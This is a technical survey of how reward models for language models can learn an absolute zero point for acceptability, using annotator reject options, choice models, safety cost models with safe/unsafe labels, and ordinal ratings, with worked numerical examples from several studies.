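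Certified references exist only for prompts that someone has already checked, so new prompts from users lack them. A refusal can serve as the reference for any prompt, but it is rarely a helpful answer. To compute percentiles, Wang and colleagues trained models to predict from the prompt alone the average and spread of its responses' scores. A developer could similarly train a model to predict the score of a "just acceptable" response, but would need acceptability labels for training.

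## Letting annotators reject every response

An annotator can supply acceptability labels while she compares responses if the form lets her reject all of them. For example, she would choose neither of the false summaries c and d. Researchers who study choice call the option to reject everything an outside option. Psychologists looked for the missing zero point long before reward models existed, and their attempts show why a reject option is the most practical way to find it.

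### Finding zero on a scale of birthday gifts

*Comparative judgments as an alternative to ratings* (Böckenholt, 2004) calls the missing zero point the common problem of comparative methods and discusses ways to locate that point. *Thurstonian-Based Analyses* (Böckenholt, 2006) credits an early solution to Thurstone and Lyle Jones, who in 1957 extended the choice task to include pairs of items offered together.

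In *The Measurement of Value*, a 1952 talk, Thurstone described the experiment while it was under way. Several hundred people said which of various objects they would rather receive as a birthday present. They also chose between bundles and single gifts, such as A and B together or C alone. Thurstone assumed that two gifts together are worth the sum of their separate values.

To see how this helps, suppose that each score s from the comparisons exceeds the true value v by the same unknown constant k. Then s(A) = v(A) + k and s(B) = v(B) + k. The bundle is a single option, so its score includes the constant only once: s(A and B) = v(A) + v(B) + k. It follows that

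s(A) + s(B) − s(A and B) = k.

If the gifts score 5 and 4 and the bundle scores 7, the constant is 2, so the gifts are worth 3 and 2 and the bundle is worth 5.

The answer depends on the assumption that values add up. Suppose the second gift pleases the recipient less because she already has the first, so the bundle is worth 4.5 and scores 6.5. The same calculation then gives a constant of 2.5, and both gifts look half a point worse than they are. A stronger effect could make a mildly welcome gift look unwelcome.

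Thurstone expected diminishing returns to be too small to notice with four or five objects. He later wrote that the experiment had located the zero point and shown that subjective values are additive. Evidence from food preferences was less clear. In *Measurement of subjective values* (1956), Gulliksen tried four rules for predicting the value of a combination from the values of its parts. A rule with diminishing returns fit best, but not markedly better than simple addition or the other two.

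Shuford, Jones and Bock (1960), in *A Rational Origin Obtained by the Method of Contingent Paired Comparisons*, instead asked people to choose between lotteries, and used the choices to work out the value of four birthday gifts relative to receiving nothing. Suppose that gifts A and B score 10 and 7, and that someone is indifferent between B and a coin toss for either A or nothing. If she values the toss at the average of its two outcomes, "nothing" must score 4. This method and the bundles gave the same zero point for the four gifts, which is reassuring because the lottery method, unlike the bundle method, doesn't assume that the values of two gifts add up.

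Neither method suits responses from a language model. Two correct answers to the question about the time in Singapore are worth little more than one, and a correct answer paired with a wrong one may be worth less than the correct answer alone. Few annotators would know how to value a coin toss between two summaries. But Shuford and colleagues' zero point was receiving nothing, which suggests the simpler approach of asking the annotator whether she would rather have no response.

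### "None of these"

Market researchers often show a shopper several products and let her choose one or "none of these". In a two-step version, she first picks the best product and then says whether she would buy it. This takes longer, but it records which product she liked best even when she wouldn't buy any of them.

Some surveys ask people to pick the most and least important of several items, then ask whether all, some or none of the items matter to them. The answer "some" places the threshold for mattering between the most and least important items, which may be far apart. People also answer "some" more often when the survey shows more items at once.

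Chatbot Arena uses the one-step format and loses some comparisons as a result. Chen and colleagues found that as voters became harder to please, the share of votes that picked a winner fell by 1.62 percentage points a month for the same pairs of models, while the share of ties stayed about the same. A second question would have kept those comparisons.

The wording of the reject option matters too. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), annotators could choose "Both bad / cannot judge". That label covers both pairs of wrong responses and items that nobody could judge reliably, so a developer can't treat every use of it as a rejection. Even a clear label doesn't help if the analysis ignores the rejection. *RSI Arena* (2026), which ranks language models from users' votes, counts "both are bad" as half a win for each model, the same as a tie.

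### Scoring rejection as zero

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, train a reward model on the rejections themselves. They use a model of choice from the economist Daniel McFadden and treat rejection as one more option. Each response i has a quality q(i), and rejection has a value C. The annotator perceives each of these values with an added random error and picks the option with the highest perceived value.

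The errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, which looks like a bell curve with a longer tail on the right. The difference between two such errors follows the logistic curve, so with only two options the model is the same as Bradley-Terry. With several responses and a reject option, the chance that she picks response i is

P(i) = e^(q(i)) / [e^C + Σ e^(q(j))],

where the sum runs over all the responses on offer. Dividing the top and bottom by e^C and writing R(i) for q(i) − C gives

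P(i) = e^(R(i)) / [1 + Σ e^(R(j))] and P(reject all) = 1 / [1 + Σ e^(R(j))].

The 1 in these formulas is e^0, because rejection now has a score of zero. The table applies the formulas to two pairs of responses with the same score gap.

| Scores | Picks the better response | Picks the worse response | Rejects both | Better response's share when she picks one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
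| −2 and −3 | 11% | 4% | 84% | 73% |

The comparisons alone would give a reward model the same 73% for both rows. The rejection rates distinguish the two pairs, and they are also needed to calculate each score, because R(i) is the natural logarithm of P(i)/P(reject all). In the first row, 67% is about 7.4 times 9%, so the score is the logarithm of 7.4, or about 2.

The loss for each record is again the negative logarithm of the probability of the annotator's choice, but unlike in the pairwise loss, the pushes on the two scores don't cancel. If the annotator picks the better response in the first row, its score is pushed up by 0.33 and the other's is pushed down by 0.24, for a net upward push of 0.09. If she rejects both, the two scores are pushed down by a total of 0.91. When the scores are at the right overall level, the many small upward pushes balance the occasional large downward ones.

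With only one response on offer, the chance that she accepts it reduces to σ(R), the model for "good" and "bad" labels.

### The annotator's standard is part of the score

Rho and Lee let the value of rejection, C(x), depend on the prompt. They expect annotators to demand more of an answer to a factual question than of creative writing, where small errors matter less. A response's score is therefore its quality minus the standard for that prompt.

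Letting annotators reject every response removes the arbitrary shift c(x), because adding a constant to the scores for one prompt would now change the predicted rejection rate. But the data still don't separate quality from the annotators' standard. The score is quality minus the standard, so a response with quality 1 and a standard of 3 gets −2, as does one with quality −2 and a standard of 0. Rho and Lee don't try to estimate the standard, C(x), since a developer who only wants to know whether annotators would accept the response doesn't need it. If a poem and an answer to a tax question get the same positive score, each met the standard for its own prompt, but this doesn't settle whether a standard that varies between prompts counts as a floor.

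### Why rebalancing the data moves the threshold

Copying rare rejections until they are as common as the other choices moves the threshold, just as reweighting "good" and "bad" labels does. Rho and Lee warn against it, citing a 1977 result by Charles Manski and Steven Lerman. Let Q be each option's share of the original records and H its share after rebalancing, with option 0 standing for rejection. The reward model then learns

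R′(i) = R(i) + log[H(i)/Q(i)] − log[H(0)/Q(0)].

Suppose annotators reject both responses 10% of the time and choose each response 45% of the time. The developer then duplicates rejections until each of the three outcomes makes up a third of the data. This lowers every score by about 1.5. Annotators would accept a response with a true score of 1 73% of the time if they saw it alone, but it now scores −0.5 and fails the threshold.

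Rho and Lee conclude that developers must not rebalance. This advice is safe but slightly stricter than their own formula requires. In this example the error is the same for every response, so a developer who recorded the original shares could subtract it. A developer who leaves out the rejections altogether, as Nvidia did with "Neither response is valid", can't make this correction.

They also suggest using the rejection rate as a diagnostic. A very high rate means the language model needs better training, while a very low one means an ordinary Bradley-Terry model may be enough. The second inference makes sense for ranking responses, but it is less convincing for a developer who wants a floor, because she may care a great deal about the 1% of cases where both responses are unacceptable. In 10,000 records, she would have about 100 such cases from which to learn the threshold.

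### When the responses are nearly the same

Rho and Lee assume that an annotator's errors about different responses are independent, so in their model, adding responses always lowers the predicted chance that she rejects them all. An annotator who sees one response with a score of 0 is predicted to reject it 50% of the time. With two such responses she rejects both 33% of the time, and with ten she rejects all of them 9% of the time.

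This is reasonable if the responses differ enough that one may suit the annotator when the others don't. But if the ten responses are copies of each other, she dislikes them all whenever she dislikes one, and the rejection rate should stay at 50%. Several responses from the same language model can be close to copies, with the same facts and the same mistakes in slightly different words.

The assumption can also distort the scores during training. Suppose annotators see two near-copies and reject both half the time. To match that rate, the model must give each response a score of −0.69, and it then predicts that annotators would reject either one alone 67% of the time instead of the true 50%. Training on pairs of similar responses would make the threshold too strict.

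Rho and Lee consider independence a tolerable approximation when all the responses answer the same prompt, but say that closely related options would need a more complex model of the errors. Böckenholt describes a weaker condition, expansion consistency, which requires only that adding options not make anyone more likely to choose an existing one. For rejection, this condition would allow the rate to stay the same when the added responses are copies of existing ones. A developer could test how much the independence assumption matters by showing some responses both alone and in sets, and checking whether the same scores fit the rejection rates in both cases.

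### A test on movie reviews

Rho and Lee tested the method on a small scale, with simulated annotators. They trained a language model with 270 million parameters to continue movie reviews in a positive tone, gave it the openings of 12,000 negative reviews, and sampled two continuations of each. An existing sentiment classifier scored every continuation from −1 (certainly negative) to 1 (certainly positive), and this score served as its "true" quality. Continuations that scored above zero counted as acceptable.

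To simulate an annotator, a program added Gumbel errors to the two quality scores and to a score of 0 for rejection, then recorded the option with the highest total. The errors were large compared with the scale, so the simulated annotator would reject two continuations with the best possible score 16% of the time, and would pick one of two continuations with the worst possible score 42% of the time. The reward model learned from 10,000 of these choices.

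The researchers then used the reward model for best-of-N selection on new reviews and counted false acceptances, where the winning response scored above zero but was unacceptable. False acceptances rose from 104 with N = 1 to 210 with N = 32, and the average true quality of the winners rose too. Drawing more responses helps when some are good, but when nearly all are bad, each new one is another chance for the reward model to overrate a bad response. The paper describes a test on 1,000 prompts, but the outcomes in its results table add up to 2,000, so it is unclear whether 210 is 21% of the cases or half that.

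To reduce these errors, Rho and Lee raised the threshold as N grew. They first looked for hard prompts among 500 others by sampling 150 responses to each. A prompt was hard if the test showed that probably fewer than 5% of its responses would score above zero. They pooled the scores of all the responses to the hard prompts and wrote F(r) for the share at or below r. The threshold τ for N responses solves

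F(τ)^N = F(0).

The left side is the chance that all N responses to a hard prompt fall at or below τ, and the right side is the chance that a single response falls at or below zero. The best of 32 responses therefore has no better chance of exceeding τ than a single response has of exceeding zero. The threshold τ was 0.26 for N = 4, 0.60 for N = 16 and 0.75 for N = 32.

In the version that worked best, the program draws 16 responses and stops if the best one scores above 0.60. Otherwise it draws 16 more and accepts the best of the 32 only if it scores above 0.75. If nothing passes, the program can return no response. False acceptances fell from 210 to 63, while average true quality fell only from 0.486 to 0.466.

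The drop in quality was small, but the stricter program turned away 548 acceptable responses, compared with 74 for ordinary best-of-32 with a threshold of zero. It accepted 65.7% of the acceptable responses instead of 95.4%. For each false acceptance it prevented, it withheld about three more acceptable responses. This could be a good trade if a person can take over when the program returns nothing, as in Rho and Lee's example of a customer service chatbot, but a bad one if the user gets no answer.

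A developer who cares more about speed can keep the threshold at zero and stop as soon as a batch contains a response that passes. This cut the average running time by 22%, but led to 225 false acceptances.

The calibration uses the reward model's own scores to decide which prompts are hard and how often their responses fail. If the model's zero point is wrong, the calibrated thresholds start from the same error. The experiment doesn't test for this, but a sample of human verdicts on the accepted responses would reveal it.

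The simulated annotators also followed the model that Rho and Lee fitted to their choices, with independent Gumbel errors and a standard of zero for every prompt. The experiment shows that the method can recover a threshold from noisy choices when its assumptions hold, even with a small language model. It doesn't test whether people's rejections fit those assumptions, or whether the method works when standards vary between prompts.

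### Rejections by real people

*Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) had already fitted the same rejection formula to human votes from Chatbot Arena. Its system predicts a score for each of 130 language models from the prompt alone. To use the "both are bad" votes, it adds an imaginary "bad" model with a score of zero. The chance that a voter rejects both answers is then 1/(1 + e^a + e^b), where a and b are the two models' scores.

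They also included ties, through the Rao-Kupper parameter θ. The chance that the first model wins becomes

e^a / (e^a + θe^b + 1),

with a matching formula for the second model, and ties take up the remaining probability. If θ is 1, there are no ties and the formulas are the same as Rho and Lee's. With θ = 2, scores of 2 and 1 give 23% ties and 9% rejections, while scores of −2 and −3 give 1% ties and 84% rejections. So a tie and a double rejection, which many datasets treat alike, have opposite implications for the level of the scores.

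Frick and colleagues trained the system on up to 1.5 million votes. They used the version with rejections to send each prompt to the model with the highest predicted score, and the resulting service reached first place on Chatbot Arena. This shows that the rejection formula can produce useful rankings from human data. But choosing the highest score doesn't use the zero point, and a developer can't tell from a language model's score on a prompt whether a particular answer is acceptable.

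Voters' standards on Chatbot Arena rose over time, a problem the simulated annotators didn't have. Chen and colleagues looked at fourteen pairs of unchanged models that voters judged often in both 2023 and 2024, and found that the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. In Rho and Lee's model, such a rise for a single pair would lower both scores by about 0.5, even though the models hadn't changed.

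Hiring a stable group of annotators wouldn't necessarily keep standards from rising. Among voters whom Chen and colleagues could follow for at least a month, the rejection rate for the same pairs rose by 1.90 percentage points a month. Voters who started later were also stricter from their first recorded vote. Across the whole site, the rejection rate was 19.4% in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, even though a typical August 2024 model would be expected to beat a typical May 2023 model 78% of the time. Quality and standards had both risen, but the rejection rate alone didn't show either change.

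The drift was similar across models, which makes it possible to correct. Chen and colleagues estimated each month's change in strictness from pairs that didn't involve a given model, then subtracted it from the votes on that model. The average upward trend fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A developer could make the same correction by mixing a fixed set of old responses into each new annotation batch, but would still have to decide which month's standard to keep.

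People agree fairly well on which responses are acceptable, at least in one recent dataset. *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when a chatbot should use what it remembers about a user's preferences, asked annotators to select every acceptable reply from four. Two annotators agreed on 88% of the individual replies, with a κ of 0.73. They selected exactly the same replies in only 62% of cases, since a single disagreement makes their selections differ. In 5% of cases, neither annotator found any reply acceptable.

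Letting annotators mark every acceptable response gives more information than having them choose one or reject them all. If an annotator chooses response *a*, developers know that she preferred *a* to nothing, but not whether *b* was also acceptable. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) collected a separate verdict on each of three responses, with a short written reason, so participants could accept several or reject them all. The 20 participants marked 625 of 963 responses as acceptable. Like other acceptability labels, though, these verdicts don't show which of two accepted responses is better.

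### Writing the rejection as a response

A developer can also keep pairwise comparisons and include a response that declines to answer. Annotators who prefer "I don't have enough information to answer this" to a proposed answer are in effect rejecting that answer. The abstention's score then serves as the threshold for acceptability. Bradley-Terry training needs no change, and best-of-N can return the abstention whenever it scores highest.

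Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, built a dataset of this kind from 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. They gave four language models each question with ten passages from a legal reference work. Each question had six such sets of passages, three with the passage containing the answer and three without it. An AI judge labeled whether each response attempted an answer and, if so, whether it was faithful to the passages, correct and complete.

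A fixed rule turned these labels into preferences. If the necessary passage was missing, the rule ranked an abstention above any attempt to answer. If the passage was there, it ranked an attempt above an abstention, and compared two attempts first on faithfulness, then on correctness and then on completeness. The researchers discarded ties, which left 1,220 preferences from 3,600 comparisons. Training on such data and more general examples improved accuracy on the legal test set by up to 25.6 percentage points. The test set also covers faithfulness, correctness and completeness, so the gain doesn't reflect abstention alone.

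In this dataset, the abstention marks whether the passages contain an answer, not whether a response is acceptable. If the right passage is present, even an answer that contradicts it ranks above an abstention, though a person who needed legal advice would probably prefer the abstention. Human annotators, or a rule that checked correctness first, could set a more useful threshold.

An abstention is a piece of text, so its wording and length can affect its score. Franzone and colleagues found that differences in length between the chosen and rejected responses strongly influenced their reward models, and that balancing the lengths helped. Rho and Lee's outside option avoids this problem because its score is zero by definition. Like any reference response, an abstention can also be unacceptable, for example if a chatbot declines to give the time in Singapore when it should have been able to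 work it out.

The legal dataset can still lose the information that both responses in a pair were unacceptable. Its abstentions came from the four language models, so a set of responses might not include one. If all four models invented an answer to a question that the passages couldn't answer, every comparison was a tie and the researchers discarded it. Adding a written abstention to every set would have recorded that all four answers were worse than not answering.

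## Training one model on comparisons and absolute labels

A developer can also compare each response with an imaginary one that, unlike a written abstention, has no text and always scores zero. An absolute label then becomes another comparison, in which an acceptable response beats the imaginary one and an unacceptable response loses to it. This lets a single model learn from both kinds of judgment together. Unlike in Nvidia's two-stage training, the absolute labels influence where the zero point falls throughout training.

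### A virtual response with a cost of zero

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) at Peking University trained a cost model on both comparisons and absolute labels. The model gives more harmful responses higher scores. Annotators first labeled each response safe or unsafe. A response counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy violation and self-harm. The annotators then ranked pairs of responses to the same prompt, once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness. The team used the helpfulness rankings to train a separate reward model.

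Write C(h) for the cost of the more harmful response in a pair and C(l) for the cost of the less harmful one. The label s is +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. The loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ(C(h) − C(l)) − log σ(s_h C(h)) − log σ(s_l C(l)).

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss, with "more harmful" in place of "better". The other two terms are the logistic loss for good and bad labels, which here raises the cost of an unsafe response and lowers the cost of a safe one.

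Suppose both responses are unsafe and the model assigns them costs of 2 and 1. The ranking term is 0.31 and the total loss is 0.75. Subtracting 3 from both costs leaves the ranking term at 0.31 but raises the total loss to 3.75, because the model now misclassifies both responses as safe.

Dai and colleagues show that the label terms are comparisons too. They posit a virtual response y₀ exactly on the border between safe and unsafe, with a cost of zero. It needs no actual text. Under Bradley-Terry, the probability that response y is more harmful than y₀ is σ(C(y) − 0) = σ(C(y)). An "unsafe" label therefore means that y was judged more harmful than y₀, and a "safe" label means it was judged less harmful.

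Pairs of unsafe responses are common in safety data. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, describes annotators who picked the better of two responses and also recorded which ones were safe. In 18% of the pairs only the preferred response was safe, in 47% both were, and in 35% neither was. In that last group, a comparison alone would record a winner that was unsafe under Meta's guidelines. Meta left out pairs in which the annotator preferred an unsafe response to a safe one. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), a later dataset, also includes harmful-or-harmless labels alongside its preferences.

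The Peking University team trained its cost model three times, as the language model improved, and once more on a balanced mix of all the data.

| Cost model | Ranking accuracy | Safe/unsafe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First round | 74.5% | 95.6% |
| Second round | 76.1% | 84.5% |
| Third round | 74.2% | 85.9% |
| All rounds together | 70.4% | 85.8% |

Between the first and second rounds, accuracy at telling safe from unsafe answers fell by 11 points while ranking accuracy rose slightly, so a developer who tracked only ranking accuracy would have missed the drop. The researchers had begun adding prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, which probably made the labels harder to predict.

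### What each part of the loss adds

Dai and colleagues also trained a policy with a plain safety classifier in place of the cost model, using the classifier's raw output as the cost. In GPT-4's evaluations, this policy improved much less in harmlessness than the one trained with the full cost model. A likely reason is that training a classifier does little to separate one unsafe response from another. Comparisons rank unsafe responses, so the policy is rewarded for making a harmful answer less harmful even before it becomes safe. This ablation supports keeping the comparisons, but it evaluates only the finished policy, not whether the cost model's zero point correctly separates safe from unsafe responses.

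Meta ran the complementary test. It trained a safety reward model on comparisons alone, then added an auxiliary loss based on the safety labels. A response counts as unsafe if its score is below zero before conversion to a probability. The extra loss raised the share of unsafe responses that fell below this threshold from 73.0% to 90.4%, but it raised ranking accuracy only from 63.7% to 64.5%. A ranking test alone would therefore have shown little of the labels' effect on which responses passed. However, *Llama 2* does not report how many safe responses fell below the threshold. Subtracting a constant from every score would also have caught more unsafe responses, but it would have rejected more safe ones too.

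### When comparisons outnumber labels

The two parts of the loss can conflict. If two responses are both safe but one is slightly riskier, the comparison pushes the riskier one's cost up and its label pushes the cost down. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) argues that the comparisons outweigh the labels as the number of responses per prompt grows, because K responses yield K(K−1)/2 comparisons but only K labels. Five responses give 10 comparisons and 5 labels, and twenty give 190 and 20.

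Their example has a very safe response, with its cost C₁ fixed at −0.9, and a second response that is also labeled safe but is a little more harmful. All ten comparisons put the second response above the first in harmfulness, and five labels call it safe. The part of the loss that depends on its cost C₂ is

10 × [−log σ(C₂ + 0.9)] + 5 × [−log σ(−C₂)].

The loss is lowest where the upward and downward pushes are equal:

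10 × σ(−C₂ − 0.9) = 5 × σ(C₂).

At C₂ = 0, the left side is 2.89 and the right side is 2.50, so C₂ keeps rising. Both sides equal 2.65 when C₂ is about 0.12, which the paper rounds to 0.1. A threshold at zero would then reject a response that had only safe labels.

The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on holding C₁ at −0.9. If C₁ can move and also has five safe labels, both the comparisons and those labels push it down. As C₁ falls, the gap between the costs widens and the comparisons push C₂ up less, until C₂'s own safe labels outweigh them. If both costs start at zero and follow gradient descent, C₂ first rises to about 0.15. It drops back below zero when C₁ reaches about −1.6, and then both keep falling. The misclassification is temporary, although stopping training early could preserve it.

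The example also counts labels differently from Safe RLHF. The Safe RLHF loss averages over pairs and includes both labels from each pair, so a response that appears in four comparisons has its label counted four times. With equal numbers of comparisons and labels, C₂ settles at −0.45 even if C₁ stays fixed at −0.9.

If the labels and comparisons are consistent and every cost can move freely, this weighting can't leave a safe response with a cost above zero. For any prompt, comparing the safe response that has the highest cost with another safe response pushes the highest cost up by at most one half, because it is already at least as high as the other cost. Comparisons with unsafe responses push it down. If it were above zero, each copy of that response's label would push it down by more than one half, so it would fall.

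*Certifiable Safe RLHF* includes a second calculation meant to show that the Safe RLHF loss penalizes a correctly ordered pair, in which the safe response has a cost of −0.92 and the unsafe one a cost of 2.61. The calculation gives a loss of 12.2, but it puts the safe response where the formula expects the more harmful one. With the responses in the right order, the loss is 0.44.

### Bounds, penalties and disagreement

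Three things could stop C₁ from falling far enough to resolve the conflict. One is a hard limit on scores. If no cost can go below −B and each response's label counts once, the comparisons push C₂ above zero when

K > 2 + e^B.

Five responses are enough when B = 0.9, but 23 are needed when B = 3 and more than 22,000 when B = 10. The Safe RLHF cost model has no such limit, and its annotators saw only three to six responses per prompt. Scores from this kind of cost model range far beyond 0.9. In *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024) scored five responses to each of 2,000 prompts, and those from a policy trained with Safe RLHF had an average cost of −11.64, with a spread of 10.14.

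A penalty on large scores has a similar but softer effect. Dai and colleagues used none in the first round and added 0.01 times the squared score in the other two. Dividing the counts in the five-response example by five leaves two comparisons and one label per response. With 0.01 times each squared cost added to the loss, the costs now settle at about −4.9 and −1.9, so the second response still passes. Raising its cost to zero would take a penalty coefficient of about 0.34.

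Disagreement among annotators is a more serious problem. Suppose 30% of annotators call each of two responses unsafe, but 95% agree that the second is more harmful. The labels imply equal costs and the comparisons imply a gap of 2.9, so no pair of costs fits both. With four comparisons for each label, the fitted costs are −2.2 and exactly 0. With any more comparisons per label, the second cost becomes positive, which marks the response as unsafe even though 70% of annotators called it safe.

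Under Safe RLHF's own weighting, with one comparison per label, the second response would have a cost of about −0.2. But if 40% of annotators called each response unsafe, that cost would rise to about +0.2, and a threshold at zero would classify the second response as unsafe even though 60% of annotators called it safe. This much disagreement is plausible, since crowdworkers in the Safe RLHF project agreed with one another on safety 66.5% of the time.

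Comparisons can't make the cost model stricter overall, because each one pushes one response's cost up and the other's down by the same amount. In the 30% example, the model's predicted unsafe rates are 10% and 50%, which still average 30%. The ranking pressure that Pandit and colleagues describe is therefore a risk mainly for borderline responses. Giving the absolute labels more weight reduces this pressure while keeping the comparisons.

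### A classifier without comparisons

Pandit and colleagues discarded them and fine-tuned Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model on 2,500 examples to label single responses. The examples included harmless answers that contained alarming words, such as an educational answer about ethical hacking. The researchers had noticed that the Safe RLHF cost model rejected a response telling a novelist that nobody can realistically pick a lock without a lockpick.

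They then generated answers to 1,000 prompts with two policies, one trained with Safe RLHF and one with their own method. Both cost models classified the answers, and human experts checked the ones each model had labeled safe.

| Policy that wrote the responses | Judge | Called safe | Confirmed safe by experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | New classifier | 786 | 714 (90.8%) |
| Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF cost model | 94 | 86 (91.5%) |
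| Certifiable Safe RLHF | New classifier | 898 | 842 (93.8%) |
| Certifiable Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF cost model | 230 | 217 (94.3%) |

The two judges were right about equally often when they labeled a response safe, but they differed in what they rejected. At least 714 of the Safe RLHF policy's responses were safe, and the older cost model accepted only 86 of them, or at most 12%, so its threshold was far too strict on these prompts.

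That is hard to reconcile with the 86% accuracy that the Peking University team measured on its own data. The new prompts included attempts to trick the model, and the two teams defined safety differently. The new classifier also had a different starting model and different training data, so we can't attribute its advantage to the lack of comparisons alone. Pandit and colleagues leave separating the effects of their changes to future work.

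A further test used XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, some harmful and some that only sound harmful. On the Safe RLHF policy's answers, the classifier scored 0.91, human judges 0.89 and the older cost model 0.07. The older model did badly on both kinds of prompt, though an overly strict judge should do well on the harmful ones if the test rewards flagging them. The counts suggest that the score mainly reflects how many answers a judge calls safe. If so, the test confirms that the older model is too strict but would not detect a judge that is too lenient.

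The ablations measured different things, so their results are compatible. Comparisons helped a policy improve, while a classifier trained on well-chosen labels was better at judging single responses. A developer could train on both, then use extra labels to check and correct the threshold.

### Two thresholds for an average and a spread

A cost of zero can mean that everyone finds a response borderline or that half the annotators find it fine and half find it appalling. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, separate these cases by giving each response an average quality r and a spread s. An annotator's impression of the response follows a normal distribution with that average and standard deviation. This is Thurstone's model with a different spread for each item. The chance that an annotator prefers response a to response b is

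P(a preferred to b) = Φ[(r_a − r_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²)],

where Φ turns a standard normal value into a probability. Adding a constant to both averages leaves the chance unchanged, as in Bradley-Terry. So does multiplying every average and every spread by the same positive number. Comparisons therefore leave both the zero point and the unit of measurement undetermined. If all the comparisons are between responses to the same prompt, both can vary from prompt to prompt.

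Two absolute thresholds solve the problem. Let τ₁ be the quality at which an annotator calls a response acceptable and τ₂ the higher quality at which she calls it good. If q₁ and q₂ are the shares of annotators who place the response above each threshold, then

q₁ = Φ[(r − τ₁)/s] and q₂ = Φ[(r − τ₂)/s].

Write z₁ and z₂ for the standard normal values that correspond to q₁ and q₂. The equations become

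r − τ₁ = s z₁ and r − τ₂ = s z₂.

Subtracting the second from the first removes r and gives the spread, and the first equation then gives the average:

s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s z₁.

The table applies these formulas with τ₁ = 0 and τ₂ = 2.

| Call it acceptable | Call it good | z₁ and z₂ | Spread | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 16% | 1 and −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 69% | 31% | 0.5 and −0.5 | 2 | 1 |

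Both responses have the same average, but annotators disagree more about the second, and twice as many find it unacceptable. With only the first threshold, an acceptance rate of 84% could mean an average of 1 with a spread of 1, or an average of 2 with a spread of 2.

A developer who only wants to know how many people would accept a response doesn't need the second threshold, because q₁ measures this directly. She needs it to tell a mildly acceptable response from a divisive one. Some normal distribution always fits two rates exactly, so it would take a third threshold to test whether the normal distribution was a reasonable assumption.

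### Acceptable, or only above the bottom of the dataset?

The proof assumes that each label comes from comparing a response's quality with fixed thresholds. Fang and colleagues used preference datasets that had no such labels, so they made their own. They scored every response with an existing reward model or a language model as judge, and subtracted the average. They then placed the two thresholds at symmetric percentiles of the score distribution. If the lower threshold is at the 20th percentile, for example, the lowest-scoring fifth of the responses fail.

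Like a percentile reference, these labels show how a response ranks, not whether it is acceptable. When the scores come from a pair-trained reward model, the labels also inherit arbitrary differences in score level between prompts. A language-model judge may score on a more meaningful scale, but setting the cutoffs by percentile discards it.

The spread also means something different. Human labels for the same response would vary because people disagree, but a reward model gives that response the same score every time. The spread that the new model learns from these scores partly reflects how hard the existing model's scores are to predict.

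Absolute labels improved rankings on RewardBench in one test by Fang and colleagues, who trained a 3-billion-parameter model on MultiPref, a dataset with split votes. With labels from the judge DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the model's accuracy was 80.4%, compared with 73.2% for the same model without labels and 71.7% for a Bradley-Terry model. On another benchmark of pairwise preferences, the model with labels scored 58.2%, slightly below Bradley-Terry's 59.3%. Some of the RewardBench gain may come from the judge's knowledge, since the other two models were not trained on its labels.

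The training method would work with human labels of "bad", "normal" and "good". Models trained with half the labels still beat nearly all the alternatives, so a developer might not need to collect many.

### Good, normal and bad regions

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, use the same three labels in a different way. Their reward model is a language model that rates a response from 1 to 9. Instead of taking the single most likely digit, they read off the probability that the model gives to each one. The chance that the chosen response beats the rejected one is the sum, over all ratings i, of

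P(chosen is rated i) × P(rejected is rated below i).

Comparisons alone don't determine how high the scores should be, even though the scale's fixed ends rule out adding 10 to every score. If the model puts all its probability on scores of 9 and 8 for two responses, it predicts with probability 1 that the first is preferred. It makes the same prediction if it puts all its probability on 2 and 1. Training on comparisons tends to push the preferred response's score toward 9 and the other's toward 1, whatever their quality.

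The labels divide the scale into three regions: 1 to 3 is bad, 4 to 6 is normal and 7 to 9 is good. If both responses are labeled bad, the sum includes only the rating pairs (2, 1), (3, 1) and (3, 2), with the winner's rating first. Training therefore rewards the model for rating the winner higher only if both ratings stay in the bad region. For example, the false summaries c and d would both be rated 3 or lower, with c above d.

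Pairs with different labels need an adjustment. If the winner is labeled good and the loser bad, all nine combinations of 7, 8 or 9 for the winner and 1, 2 or 3 for the loser count equally, so training doesn't favor rating the winner 9 rather than 7. Chen and colleagues restore that preference by widening the set of allowed combinations into a triangle, which they call region flooding. The wider set must include some ratings outside the labeled regions, so the labels influence the model's ratings but don't strictly limit them.

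Most of the labels came from GPT-4o, which scored each response on several qualities. A response's level depended on which fixed interval its average score fell into. The researchers then checked mathematics and coding answers against the correct solutions and marked wrong ones as bad, so for those tasks the meaning of "bad" doesn't depend on the rest of the dataset.

Adding the labels hardly changed the ranking results. The 32-billion-parameter model's average over four benchmarks went from 74.2 to 73.9. Its ranking accuracy rose by 1.2 points on tasks with verifiable answers and fell by 2.4 points on RewardBench. In a separate test, the model had to place RewardBench responses in the right region. With the labels, its accuracy on this test apparently rose from 81.0% to 90.9%, and the typical gap between its confidence and its accuracy shrank from 10.6 to 5.2 points.

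Training on comparisons still helped. A model trained only to predict the three labels, which scored each response by its expected level, averaged 70.6 on the ranking benchmarks. Because this test used the same data, it is more direct evidence for Safe RLHF's ablation result than the later classifier is against it.

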